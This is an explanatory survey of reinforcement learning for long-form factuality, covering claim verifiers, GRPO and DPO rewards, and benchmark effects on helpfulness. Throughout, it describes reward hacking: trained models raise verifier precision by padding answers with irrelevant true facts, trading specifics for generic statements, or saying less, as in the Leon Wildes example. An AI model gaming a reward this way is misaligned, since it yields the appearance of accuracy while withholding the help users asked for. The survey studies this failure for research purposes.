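# Effects of long-form factuality reinforcement learning on helpfulness and other capabilities

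## How claim-checking rewards work and how helpfulness is measured

Long-form factuality reinforcement learning trains language models to make fewer false statements in answers of a paragraph or more. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. The reward comes from a claim verifier, an automatic pipeline that splits an answer into single factual claims, retrieves evidence and labels each claim supported or unsupported. Training starts from a base model, which in this literature usually means a model that already follows instructions. Most published experiments date from August 2025 or later and use open models of about 4 to 32 billion parameters.

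A model can become more accurate by saying less, because a short biography has less room for error than a full page and a refusal contains no claims to get wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) acknowledged this in *FActScore*, which introduced claim-by-claim scoring. Their metric excludes prompts that a model declines, so a model that declines often or states few facts may score higher. Asked for biographies, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of requests, while InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, declined only 0.5%. Some of ChatGPT's lead in accuracy (58.3% of facts supported, against 42.5%) presumably comes from that difference. They also found that facts late in an answer are less accurate than facts near the start, so an answer that stops early will tend to score better even if the model has learned nothing. A reported fall in hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) therefore means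 little unless we also know how the content of the answers, the model's willingness to answer, and its other skills changed.

### From an answer to a score

The most widely used verifier in this research is VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer presented in *VERISCORE* (2024). To see how it works, suppose a user asks what the Eiffel Tower is, and a model replies: "The Eiffel Tower is a wrought-iron tower in Paris. Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1889 World's Fair. It remained the tallest structure in the world until 1950, and it has three levels that visitors can enter. The view at sunset is unforgettable."

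VeriScore first runs a language model over the answer one sentence at a time. The model also sees the neighbouring sentences, so that it can replace "it" with "the Eiffel Tower". It writes out each verifiable claim, meaning a statement about an event or a state of affairs that a reliable source could confirm. Four claims come out of this answer:

1. The Eiffel Tower is a wrought-iron tower in Paris.
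2. Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower for the 1889 World's Fair.
3. The Eiffel Tower remained the tallest structure in the world until 1950.
4. The Eiffel Tower has three levels that visitors can enter.

The remark about the sunset yields no claim, because VeriScore ignores opinions, advice and fiction. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google Search query and keeps up to ten results. A language model accepts the claim only if those results support every part of it. Three of the four claims pass. Claim 3 fails because the Chrysler Building in New York became taller than the tower in 1930.

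Write T for the number of extracted claims and S for the number of supported ones. The usual measures are then:

- Factual precision: P = S / T. The long-form hallucination rate is 1 − P.
- Detail level: S itself.
- Recall at K: R = min(1, S / K), where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage.
- F1@K: 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 0 if S is 0.

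With K set to 6 for the sake of the example, the answer and three variations on it score as follows.

| Version of the answer | S / T | Precision | Recall at K | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 / 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Without the false claim | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| First sentence only | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| As written, plus three true facts about the Paris metro | 6 / 7 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

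Precision alone does not distinguish the careful correction from the one-sentence stub, so F1@K also includes recall, which does. But none of these formulas measures whether a claim addresses the question, and the version with the metro facts gets the highest F1@K. Filler claims are true claims, like these metro facts, that do not answer the prompt.

Another weakness of F1@K is that K depends on which models are being compared. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that these models produce in a given domain, so the same answer can score differently when the models change. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the pool of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Papers also define K differently, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) counts only supported claims when taking the median. F1@K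 values from different papers are thus hard to compare. Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider K too arbitrary to be useful and report the detail level instead.

VeriScore counts a claim as "unsupported" whether the search results contradict it or are merely inconclusive, so a reward built on it discourages true statements that are hard to find on the web along with false ones. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims by hand, the search results supported 55% and contradicted under 3%. The results were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so, often because none mentioned some part of the claim. When Amatya and colleagues checked 300 verdicts by hand, VeriScore matched the human consensus on 84% of the claims. Where both annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so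 measured precision is more likely too low than too high.

### From a score to a training signal

A factuality reward is any training score computed from the verifier's judgment. The simplest is precision. Most recent work optimizes the reward with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve math problems.

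One GRPO update goes like this. The current model writes a group of N answers to the same prompt, and the verifier scores each. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer, which is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) / N

Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to make the words in answers with a positive advantage more probable and the words in answers with a negative advantage less probable. Clipping limits how much a single answer can change the model. The original version also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Xilun Chen and colleagues omit this step and use groups of four answers.

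If four answers about the Eiffel Tower have precisions of 0.75, 1.00, 0.50 and 0.75, their average is 0.75 and their advantages are 0, +0.25, −0.25 and 0. If the answer with a precision of 1.00 is the one-sentence stub, the update makes stubs more likely. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones within it. The update also reinforces whatever else the high-scoring answers have in common, such as brevity, vagueness or a cautious tone, along with their accuracy. When all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

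The main brake on such drift is the KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart). Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(current model, base model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In GRPO the penalty enters the training loss directly and leaves the reward untouched, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having it. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

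They also restate the known result that the optimal model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its base-model probability times exp(reward / β). Suppose two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.25. With β = 1, the optimal model is about 1.3 times as likely to give the better answer as the worse one. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 12. A small β therefore lets training change the model a lot, including in ways nobody intended. Values used in practice are much smaller still. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used 0.001 for one model and 0.003 for another. At such values the theoretical optimum is very far from the base model, but how far training moves the model also depends on when it stops.

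GRPO is an online method, meaning the model learns from answers it has just written. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, is offline in its standard form. Developers collect pairs of answers in advance and mark the better one in each pair. The algorithm then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against the base model. To build such pairs for factuality, Xilun Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt, ran VeriScore on each, and picked the two with the widest gap in precision. They kept a pair only if the gap exceeded 0.1 and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Without the length limit, the model would learn to write short answers, because the more accurate answer in a pair tends to be shorter.

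The weakness of the offline approach is that the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. As Tong Chen and colleagues point out, even the "better" answers contain errors, and the model keeps learning from them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares training on fixed and fresh answers in general chat, with a preference model as the reward and no factuality check. The starting model won 27.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark described below. Offline DPO raised this to 53.2%, GRPO to 75.2%, and DPO with freshly written answers to 83.1%. In that setting, switching to fresh answers affected the win rate more than choosing between DPO and GRPO.

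### Faster verifiers and the move to online training

In 2023 and 2024 researchers used verifiers mostly to prepare offline data. FactTune ranked a model's own answers by FActScore and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. FLAME and FactAlign, both from 2024, also learned from answers scored in advance. The verifiers were too slow for online training, which needs a score for every new answer within seconds. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, using 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues trained one model to extract and judge all claims in a single pass. It was 6.6 times faster, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. Xilun Chen and colleagues, whose method first appeared in August 2025, kept VeriScore's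 separate steps but sent the requests for all sentences, searches and claims in parallel. This cut the time per answer from about 2 minutes to under 5 seconds, though the verifier alone occupied 32 high-end graphics processors. Their online training used some 4,000 prompts with four answers each. Checking those 16,000 answers one after another would take less than a day at the new speed, compared with 22 days before. In October 2025 Tong Chen and colleagues dropped claim extraction for Binary RAR, which compares the whole answer with documents gathered beforehand and processes two to four times as many answers in the same time as a VeriScore reward.

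### Yardsticks for side effects

Verifier scores cover only the factual claims in an answer, so researchers also run the model on standard benchmarks before and after training to see what else changes. Tong Chen and colleagues assembled the broadest set so far, with ten benchmarks that recur throughout the literature.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Chat quality on 805 typical user instructions, by the verdict of a judge model |
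| Arena-Hard | Chat quality on 500 difficult, mostly technical user prompts, also by a judge model |
| IFEval | Obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count |
| BBH | Reasoning on a collection of hard and varied tasks |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math word problems |
| Minerva | Harder math problems that need several steps |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions that must pass tests |
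| MBPP | Basic Python programming problems |
| PopQA | Short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects |
| GPQA | Difficult multiple-choice science questions written by experts |

The two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, come closest to what people mean by helpfulness. In AlpacaEval, a judge model based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimates which is better. The win rate is the average of these estimates over all prompts. Arena-Hard, introduced by Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, works in much the same way. Its judge rates each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges may favour a position. IFEval, introduced by Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, needs no judge because its prompts,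 about 500 in total, use 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify.

Answer length strongly affects judge models' preferences, and factuality training often changes length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same prompts moved the score only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

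A win rate also depends on the opponent, which varies across factuality papers. Xilun Chen and colleagues compare the trained model with its own base model, so 50% means no change. Tong Chen and colleagues report standard AlpacaEval scores, on which their base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 54.7% before factuality training. A score of 54% would therefore be a small gain over the base model in the first setup but a small loss in the second.

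One study runs PopQA and GPQA with two different prompts. The first invites the model to write "I don't know" when unsure, and the researchers count wrong answers. The second requires the model's best guess, and they count right answers. A model that has become more willing to decline will give fewer wrong answers under the first prompt, but only a model that has lost knowledge should give fewer right answers under the second. Using both prompts therefore separates two changes that a single accuracy figure would mix together.

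## Why rewarding factuality alone makes answers less helpful

A claim verifier gives a true statement the same credit whether or not it answers the question. This matters because a model can raise its factual precision by changing which facts it mentions, as well as by correcting errors. In experiments by two research teams, precision rose by about 20 points or more while judge models rated the answers less favorably.

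### When an extra claim raises the reward

The incentive is easiest to see in the precision term that Xilun Chen and colleagues used at Meta. Let F be the number of supported claims in an answer (S in the previous section) and T the number of all claims. The reward is

R = F / (T + 1)

The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also lowers the score of very short answers. An answer whose claims are all true scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty, whereas plain precision would be 1 in all three cases. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at equal precision, the answer with more claims scores higher.

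Now add one claim, and let p be the probability that the verifier accepts it. The expected reward becomes (F + p) / (T + 2), so the addition pays off on average only if

(F + p) / (T + 2) > F / (T + 1)

Multiplying both sides by (T + 1)(T + 2) gives (F + p)(T + 1) > F(T + 2). Subtracting F(T + 1) from both sides leaves p(T + 1) > F, and hence

p > F / (T + 1)

The right-hand side is R, the reward the answer already had. A new claim works like a new exam grade, which raises a student's average only if it is higher than the average so far. Similarly, cutting a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of passing is below R.

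Xilun Chen and colleagues report average claim counts for their base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after training on this term alone. We can use these counts to estimate the threshold at both points.

| Model | Supported claims (F) | All claims (T) | Threshold F / (T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.5 | 45.6 | 0.50 |
| After precision-only training | 30.0 | 40.1 | 0.73 |

Adding a claim with a 60% chance of passing, such as a guess at the year a little-known lawyer was born, raises the expected reward of the base model's average answer by 0.002 but lowers that of the trained model's average answer by 0.003. Adding a claim with a 99% chance of passing raises the expected reward for both models, by 0.010 and 0.006 respectively. Each effect is small, but replacing ten 60% claims with ten 99% claims in the trained model's answer would raise its expected reward by almost 0.1.

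The threshold differs from answer to answer, so the averages are only a rough guide. On biographies, where the base model's precision is 25.9%, the threshold starts near 0.25, so even weak guesses can raise the reward. On LongFact, a set of questions about specific objects and concepts, precision starts at 60.0% and the threshold at about 0.59. Both thresholds rise as the model improves, so a claim that would raise the reward early in training can lower it later.

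Here, p is the chance that the verifier accepts a claim, which is not quite the chance that the claim is true. VeriScore also rejects claims it cannot confirm, so an accurate but obscure detail can have a lower p than a truism. GRPO can favor safe claims without the model ever calculating p, because it compares a handful of answers to the same prompt, and those that happen to contain more safe claims tend to receive higher rewards.

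### Where the safe claims come from

Once a model stops including guesses, it may have few specific facts about the subject left to offer. It can still add general statements and facts about related subjects, which are plentiful and almost always pass the verifier.

In an early experiment, Xilun Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" Wildes was the New York lawyer who defended John Lennon against deportation in the 1970s. The model answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to explain immigration law instead, which it did with a long series of correct facts. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

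An example with invented numbers shows why training would reinforce such an answer. Suppose one answer makes ten claims about Wildes's life and the verifier accepts six, for a reward of 6/11, or 0.55. A second answer makes only two safe claims about him and earns 2/3, or 0.67. A third makes the same two claims, adds twenty correct ones about immigration law, and earns 22/23, or 0.96. If these three answers form a GRPO group, the average reward is 0.72, and only the third answer has a positive advantage. The update makes it more likely and the other two less likely, including the first, which answers the question most fully. Xilun Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a useless model would score very well by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in response to every question.

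General statements can also raise a factuality score while staying on the subject. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed this by fine-tuning models to write uninformative biographies. In one example, a model states that the footballer Adil Rami is a professional player, is part of a squad and plays in a league. Such text raised the precision of Mistral-7B, an open model, from 54.0% to 83.0% by FActScore. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2%. When Jiang and colleagues counted only claims that were informative and did not repeat each other, the two fine-tuned models' scores fell to 36.2% and 0.7%, respectively. The experiment shows how much precision a model can gain without any knowledge, but not that reinforcement learning would produce this behavior unaided, since the researchers wrote the training examples.

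Xilun Chen and colleagues print a pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York that show a milder version of this. The base model states that the emergency department receives over 170,000 visits a year, a figure they mark as false. The trained model calls it "one of the busiest in New York City", which is an improvement because it is correct and easy to confirm, though vaguer. But the trained model also writes that the hospital offers a broad range of medical specialties and is equipped to handle emergencies, which is true of almost any large hospital. This model's reward included a relevance term, so training for precision alone could well make answers even more generic.

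### Online training without a relevance term

To measure the effect, Xilun Chen and colleagues trained versions of the same Llama model with parts of their reward switched off. They tested each version on six sets of fact-seeking prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared that version's answers with the base model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
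| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision term and detail bonus | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |

After precision-only training, the average answer had 6.5 more supported claims and 12 fewer unsupported ones. The judge still preferred the base model's answers more often than not. Xilun Chen and colleagues attribute this to the trained model including facts that were less relevant to the question.

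The detail bonus was meant to discourage very short answers. It adds λ × log(1 + F) to the reward, with the weight λ set to 0.01 in this run. The bonus produced more detail, and precision also rose, but the win rate dropped by another 6.6 points. The researchers found that the model had padded its answers with general, correct statements that were less relevant to the question. Brevity is unlikely to have caused the drop, because these answers contained more claims in total than the base model's (48.8 against 45.6).

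The bonus is so small that it can hardly account for the eight additional supported claims. At the trained model's average counts, it lowers the threshold for a new claim only from 0.73 to 0.72 and increases the reward for a near-certain claim by about 5%. Perhaps the bonus merely sped up a change that the precision term already favoured, in which case longer precision-only training might have produced much the same result. Going by the average counts, this run's answers would score 0.77 on the precision term, compared with 0.73 for the model trained on it alone. Chance could also play a part, because the paper gives one result per reward and no spread across repeated runs.

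Irrelevant facts might not be the only cause of the low win rates, but the new answer format alone does not explain them. The trained models write out their reasoning before they answer, which they learned in a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. In that stage, the base model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts and then trained on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9% and the number of supported claims fell to 17.5, but the win rate stayed at 51.0% and dropped only after this stage.

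A more serious possibility is that the judge rewards invented details. The base model's answers are full of specific names, dates and numbers, many of them false, and a judge that cannot check them may rate them as informative. In that case, any method that removes false details would lower the win rate. The best evidence against this is that adding a relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% while precision stayed at 68.1%, close to that of the precision-only run. So greater accuracy does not by itself lower the win rate, at least with this judge. This result has not been independently confirmed. Amatya and colleagues found no clear difference between training with and without the relevance term, but their runs were about a tenth as long and the reward barely changed.

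### Offline training on answers of similar length

DPO on pairs ranked by precision lowered the win rate too. Xilun Chen and colleagues trained the supervised model on 3,700 of their length-matched pairs. Average precision rose by 22.8 points over the base model, almost as much as with online training, but the win rate fell to 37.8%.

| Prompts | Precision, base model → DPO | Supported claims, base model → DPO | Win rate |
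|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.7% | 36.8 → 32.4 | 47.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.5% | 30.7 → 26.6 | 33.7% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.2% | 30.7 → 33.9 | 32.5% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 46.6% | 10.3 → 12.1 | 48.3% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 50.9% | 7.8 → 16.4 | 30.1% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 79.7% | 28.3 → 33.0 | 35.0% |
| Average | 45.0% → 67.8% | 23.5 → 25.7 | 37.8% |

Length matching kept the model from simply learning to write less, and the number of supported claims rose on four of the six prompt sets. But when two answers are equally long, the more precise one is often the one with safer claims, so the model could still learn to favor such claims.

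The results on individual prompt sets partly fit this explanation. The win rate was lowest on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-checked prompts, where the number of supported claims more than doubled. It stayed closest to 50% on Biography and LongFact, whose prompts each name one person, object or concept. Almost any fact about a person belongs in a biography, so answers have less room to drift off topic. FAVA, a set of information-seeking questions, fits less well because its win rate was low even though the number of supported claims fell. Xilun Chen and colleagues did not measure the relevance of each claim, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

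DPO doesn't always reduce helpfulness this much. When Tong Chen and colleagues trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B on similar pairs with the same length limit, its AlpacaEval score fell only from 54.7% to 53.0%. But its long-form hallucination rate also fell less, by 8.5 points.

### The same reward on Qwen3

Tong Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B online, using GRPO with VeriScore as the only reward. The prompts were everyday requests from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots, which the team had filtered for factual content. The team presents these runs as a comparison with Meta's method, but the reward measured only the percentage of correct claims, not relevance. The runs therefore show the effect of claim checking alone and do not test Meta's complete recipe.

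| Model | Long-form hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 61.9% | 54.7% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 40.6% | 42.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.2% | 41.7% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 46.9% | 38.4% | 11.7% |

On the larger model, the AlpacaEval score fell by almost a quarter and the Arena-Hard score by a fifth. Both benchmarks cover general chat, so the decline extended beyond the fact-seeking questions that Xilun Chen and colleagues tested. The AlpacaEval win rates are controlled for length and the Arena-Hard scores for style, so the judges' usual preference for long answers should explain little of the decline. Tong Chen and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to prevent further losses, so the fall on the 8B model might otherwise have been larger. Math and code scores hardly changed.

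The 4B model lost 3.3 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 12.5 for the 8B model, although its hallucination rate fell almost as far. Model size may be part of the reason, but the team also used a stronger KL penalty for the 4B model (0.003, against 0.001 for the 8B model), which holds a model closer to its original style. In tests with their own binary reward, the weaker penalty led to very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. They report no VeriScore run with the two penalties swapped, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from size.

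Tong Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore-trained model wrote superficial, high-level text, while a model trained on their own reward gave structured guidance with many details. They note that the VeriScore-trained model could gain reward without helping the user by adding correct but irrelevant information or by replacing informative details with trivially true statements. The answer about Leon Wildes, which came from a different base model and laboratory, matches the first pattern.

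Verifier errors could in principle explain the loss of helpfulness. If VeriScore rejects true but obscure details, a model will learn to avoid them, and a more accurate verifier might solve the problem. Tong Chen and colleagues partly tested this idea with a variant that counted a claim against the answer only if the retrieved documents contradicted it. The model still learned to make correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. No longer penalizing claims that merely lacked evidence was therefore not enough, which again suggests that the cause is the lack of any reward for answering the question.

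Models seem to make fewer claims in some set-ups and more generic claims in others. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on a FActScore reward and found that the models consistently gave up recall for precision, covering fewer of the relevant facts. The 2026 conference version of the paper by Tong Chen and colleagues mentions both outcomes for VeriScore, "fewer or more generic claims". The exact reward formula probably matters. Under plain precision, an answer whose claims are all true already has the highest possible score, so adding claims cannot improve it. Under F / (T + 1), an answer with ten true claims still gains from an eleventh if that claim has more than a 91% chance of passing. With fifty true claims, the chance must exceed 98%. This smoothing reduces the advantage of very short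 answers, but the claims most likely to meet these thresholds are the obvious ones.

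## Combining factuality rewards with preference and relevance rewards

To keep accurate answers on topic, researchers add a second score to the factuality reward. It may come from a judge model, a preference model (trained to predict which answers people like) or a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain. They must then decide how far a high score on one measure can offset a low score on the other. Most methods add the scores with fixed weights, and at least one multiplies them. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng et al., 2025) was an early attempt. According to Xilun Chen and colleagues, it combined an ordinary preference model with verifiers such as FActScore and used the result for DPO.

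### Adding a judge's verdict

The full reward in Meta's factual reasoning recipe, by Xilun Chen and colleagues, is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

As before, F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The relevance term, J, is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the base model, and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1 instead.

The judge is the base model itself, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It first writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether that answer or the trained model's is better. One prompt produces both the comparison answer and the verdict, so the team does not need a separate copy of the model. The verdict also measures whether answers have become worse than they were before training, which the team wanted to prevent. However, the judge can be no stronger than the base model, and the team did not try a stronger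 one. The team instructs the judge not to verify facts, since VeriScore already does that. This keeps the two signals separate, but the judge can then reward an invented detail as readily as a true one. It may also favor its own answer, although the team warns against this in the prompt.

In every run with a judge, μ was 0.1, so a win adds 0.1 to the reward however much better the answer is. Take four answers to one prompt, with invented numbers and no detail bonus (λ = 0):

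| Answer | F / T | F / (T + 1) | Judge prefers it | Reward | Advantage without judge | Advantage with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 / 23 | 0.75 | yes | 0.85 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| B | 16 / 19 | 0.80 | no | 0.80 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| C | 27 / 29 | 0.90 | no | 0.90 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| D | 14 / 19 | 0.70 | yes | 0.80 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The verdict lifts A above B, which was 0.05 ahead of A on precision. D, which was 0.10 behind B, now ties with it. A stays behind C, which was 0.15 ahead of it, so the update still favors C most, even if C's precision comes from filler claims. In the Leon Wildes example from the previous section, the answer full of immigration law scored 0.96 and the most informative one scored 0.55, so a win for the informative answer would not have changed their order.

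About 3,700 of some 4,000 prompts yielded a DPO pair with a gap above 0.1. But most answers in a group are closer together than these pairs, and GRPO responds only to differences within the group. In the table, the standard deviation is about 0.06 for the relevance term and about 0.09 for the precision term. So the judge can supply a large share of the training signal despite its small weight.

### The detail bonus and the headline result

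Xilun Chen and colleagues trained three versions with the judge, changing only the weight of the detail bonus.

| λ | μ | Precision | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

With λ at 0.1, the model wrote 88% more supported claims than the base model, but the judge again preferred the base model's answers. The reward formula helps explain why. If log is the natural logarithm, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, two-thirds of the reward for a win. With λ at 0.01, doubling adds only 0.007. The larger bonus also encourages riskier claims. At the average claim counts of the run without a bonus, a new claim needs a 71% chance of passing the verifier to raise the expected reward, and setting λ to 0.1 lowers this threshold to about 63%.

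Adding the relevance term lowers precision, by an amount that depends on the rest of the reward. Without a detail bonus, adding the judge raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points. With the bonus at λ = 0.01, it raised the win rate by 14.9 points, from 36.9% to 51.8%, but lowered precision by 7.4 points. In the much shorter rerun by Amatya and colleagues, the judge preferred the trained model's answers only about a third of the time.

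The abstract that Xilun Chen and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 conference describes a reward for precision, detail and relevance. It reports a hallucination rate 23.1 points lower, 23% more detail and no degradation in helpfulness. Those figures come from the run with λ = 0, so the headline model had no detail bonus. Its results differ a good deal between prompt sets:

| Prompts | Gain in precision (points) | Win rate |
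|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 19.4 | 65.2% |
| Biography | 21.2 | 59.8% |
| FactBench-Hard | 23.8 | 52.8% |
| FAVA | 22.0 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 19.5 | 50.4% |
| Factory-Hard | 32.6 | 47.1% |
| Average | 23.1 | 54.4% |

"No degradation" refers to the average in the last row, which counts each prompt set equally. The judge's preference is clear on LongFact and Biography, which account for nearly all of the gain, and roughly even on the other four sets, which average 50.4%. FAVA has only 141 prompts, so chance alone could move its win rate by about 8 points in either direction. The result on Factory-Hard is also too close to 50% to establish a loss.

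All six sets consist of fact-seeking prompts. In their conclusion, Xilun Chen and colleagues cite an AlpacaEval win rate above 50% as a sign that general instruction following did not suffer. However, they used AlpacaEval's judge prompt but not its full set of instructions. They did test on AlpacaFact, a subset of 241 fact-seeking AlpacaEval instructions, where the result was a tie. They report no scores for math, code or instruction following.

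The final model's win rate is about 17 points higher than that of the model trained offline with DPO. About 11 of these points come from the relevance term and the other 6 from the change of training method.

### Rewarding coverage of the right facts

A judge's verdict does not identify the information missing from a response. Li and colleagues at Baidu addressed this with KLCF (Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework), which rewards a model for stating particular facts. Before training, the starting model answers each question eight times. A larger model checks the claims in these answers against Wikipedia, and the most relevant supported claims form a checklist, with about 11 items per question for a 14B model. The checklist therefore contains only facts that the model could already state.

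During training, a verifier marks each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Three scores follow:

- Recall: consistent items / all items.
- Checklist precision: consistent items / (consistent + contradicted items).
- Truthfulness: the average score of all claims in the answer, from a model trained to recognize false claims without looking anything up.

The reward is

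R = κ × recall + γ × checklist precision + τ × truthfulness + 0.1 × preference score + length penalty + format penalty

where κ, γ and τ add up to 1. The preference score comes from a small preference model and is meant to keep the text readable. The length penalty is zero up to 850 tokens (word pieces) and reaches −1 at 2,048.

If the checklist is about Leon Wildes, facts about immigration law don't raise the recall score, but they can still raise the truthfulness score. Whether such filler increases the overall reward depends on the weights, as an invented example shows. The example leaves out the preference score and the penalties.

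| Answer | Recall | Checklist precision | Truthfulness | Reward with κ = γ = 0.25, τ = 0.5 | Reward with κ = 0.4, γ = 0.2, τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, some errors | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mostly filler | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Li and colleagues tested several weightings on Qwen2.5-14B, starting from the pretrained model without instruction training. The win rates compare each trained model with this starting model, which was prompted with ten example answers. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders.

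| κ, γ, τ | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate | Factory-Hard precision | Factory-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.5% | – | 31.4% | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 67.2% | 95.0% | 26.6% | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 68.9% | 96.4% | 25.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 70.6% | 95.4% | 32.3% | 70.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 (chosen) | 70.4% | 94.6% | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 76.1% | 49.2% | 43.5% | 22.9% |
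| 0, 0, 1 | 79.3% | 36.8% | 49.2% | 15.3% |

The runs without a reward for recall had the highest precision, but their win rates collapsed even though the reward still included the preference score, with a weight of 0.1. Meta's relevance term had the same nominal weight and kept the win rate above 50%. One possible reason is that Meta's judge compares each answer with the base model's and always returns 0 or 1, whereas a preference model may give similar scores to answers in the same group.

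With no weight on truthfulness, the model won 81.5% of comparisons on Factory-Hard even though its precision dropped by almost 5 points. Li and colleagues describe the judge as ranking answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, but they ask it only which answer people would prefer, according to the prompt in their appendix.

Win rates near 95% against a pretrained model are less impressive because such a model is easy to beat. In a harder test, KLCF training started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. The trained model won 97.6% of comparisons on LongFact and 67.1% on Factory-Hard, while precision rose by only 2 points and 1 point, respectively. Recall at 64 on LongFact rose from 0.41 to 0.69. The researchers removed the preference model for this run and relied on a KL penalty, so the high win rates did not depend on a preference reward. The paper gives no length-controlled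 win rates, so longer answers may explain much of these results.

Another of their results supports the same conclusion. A Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers won 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact after GRPO training with FActScore as the reward. When the team also rewarded the number of claims, it won 70.3%, compared with 79.3% for KLCF. Rewarding quantity thus achieved most of the gain in win rate without any checklist. The team used four test sets, all of which measure long-form factuality, and reported no general benchmarks.

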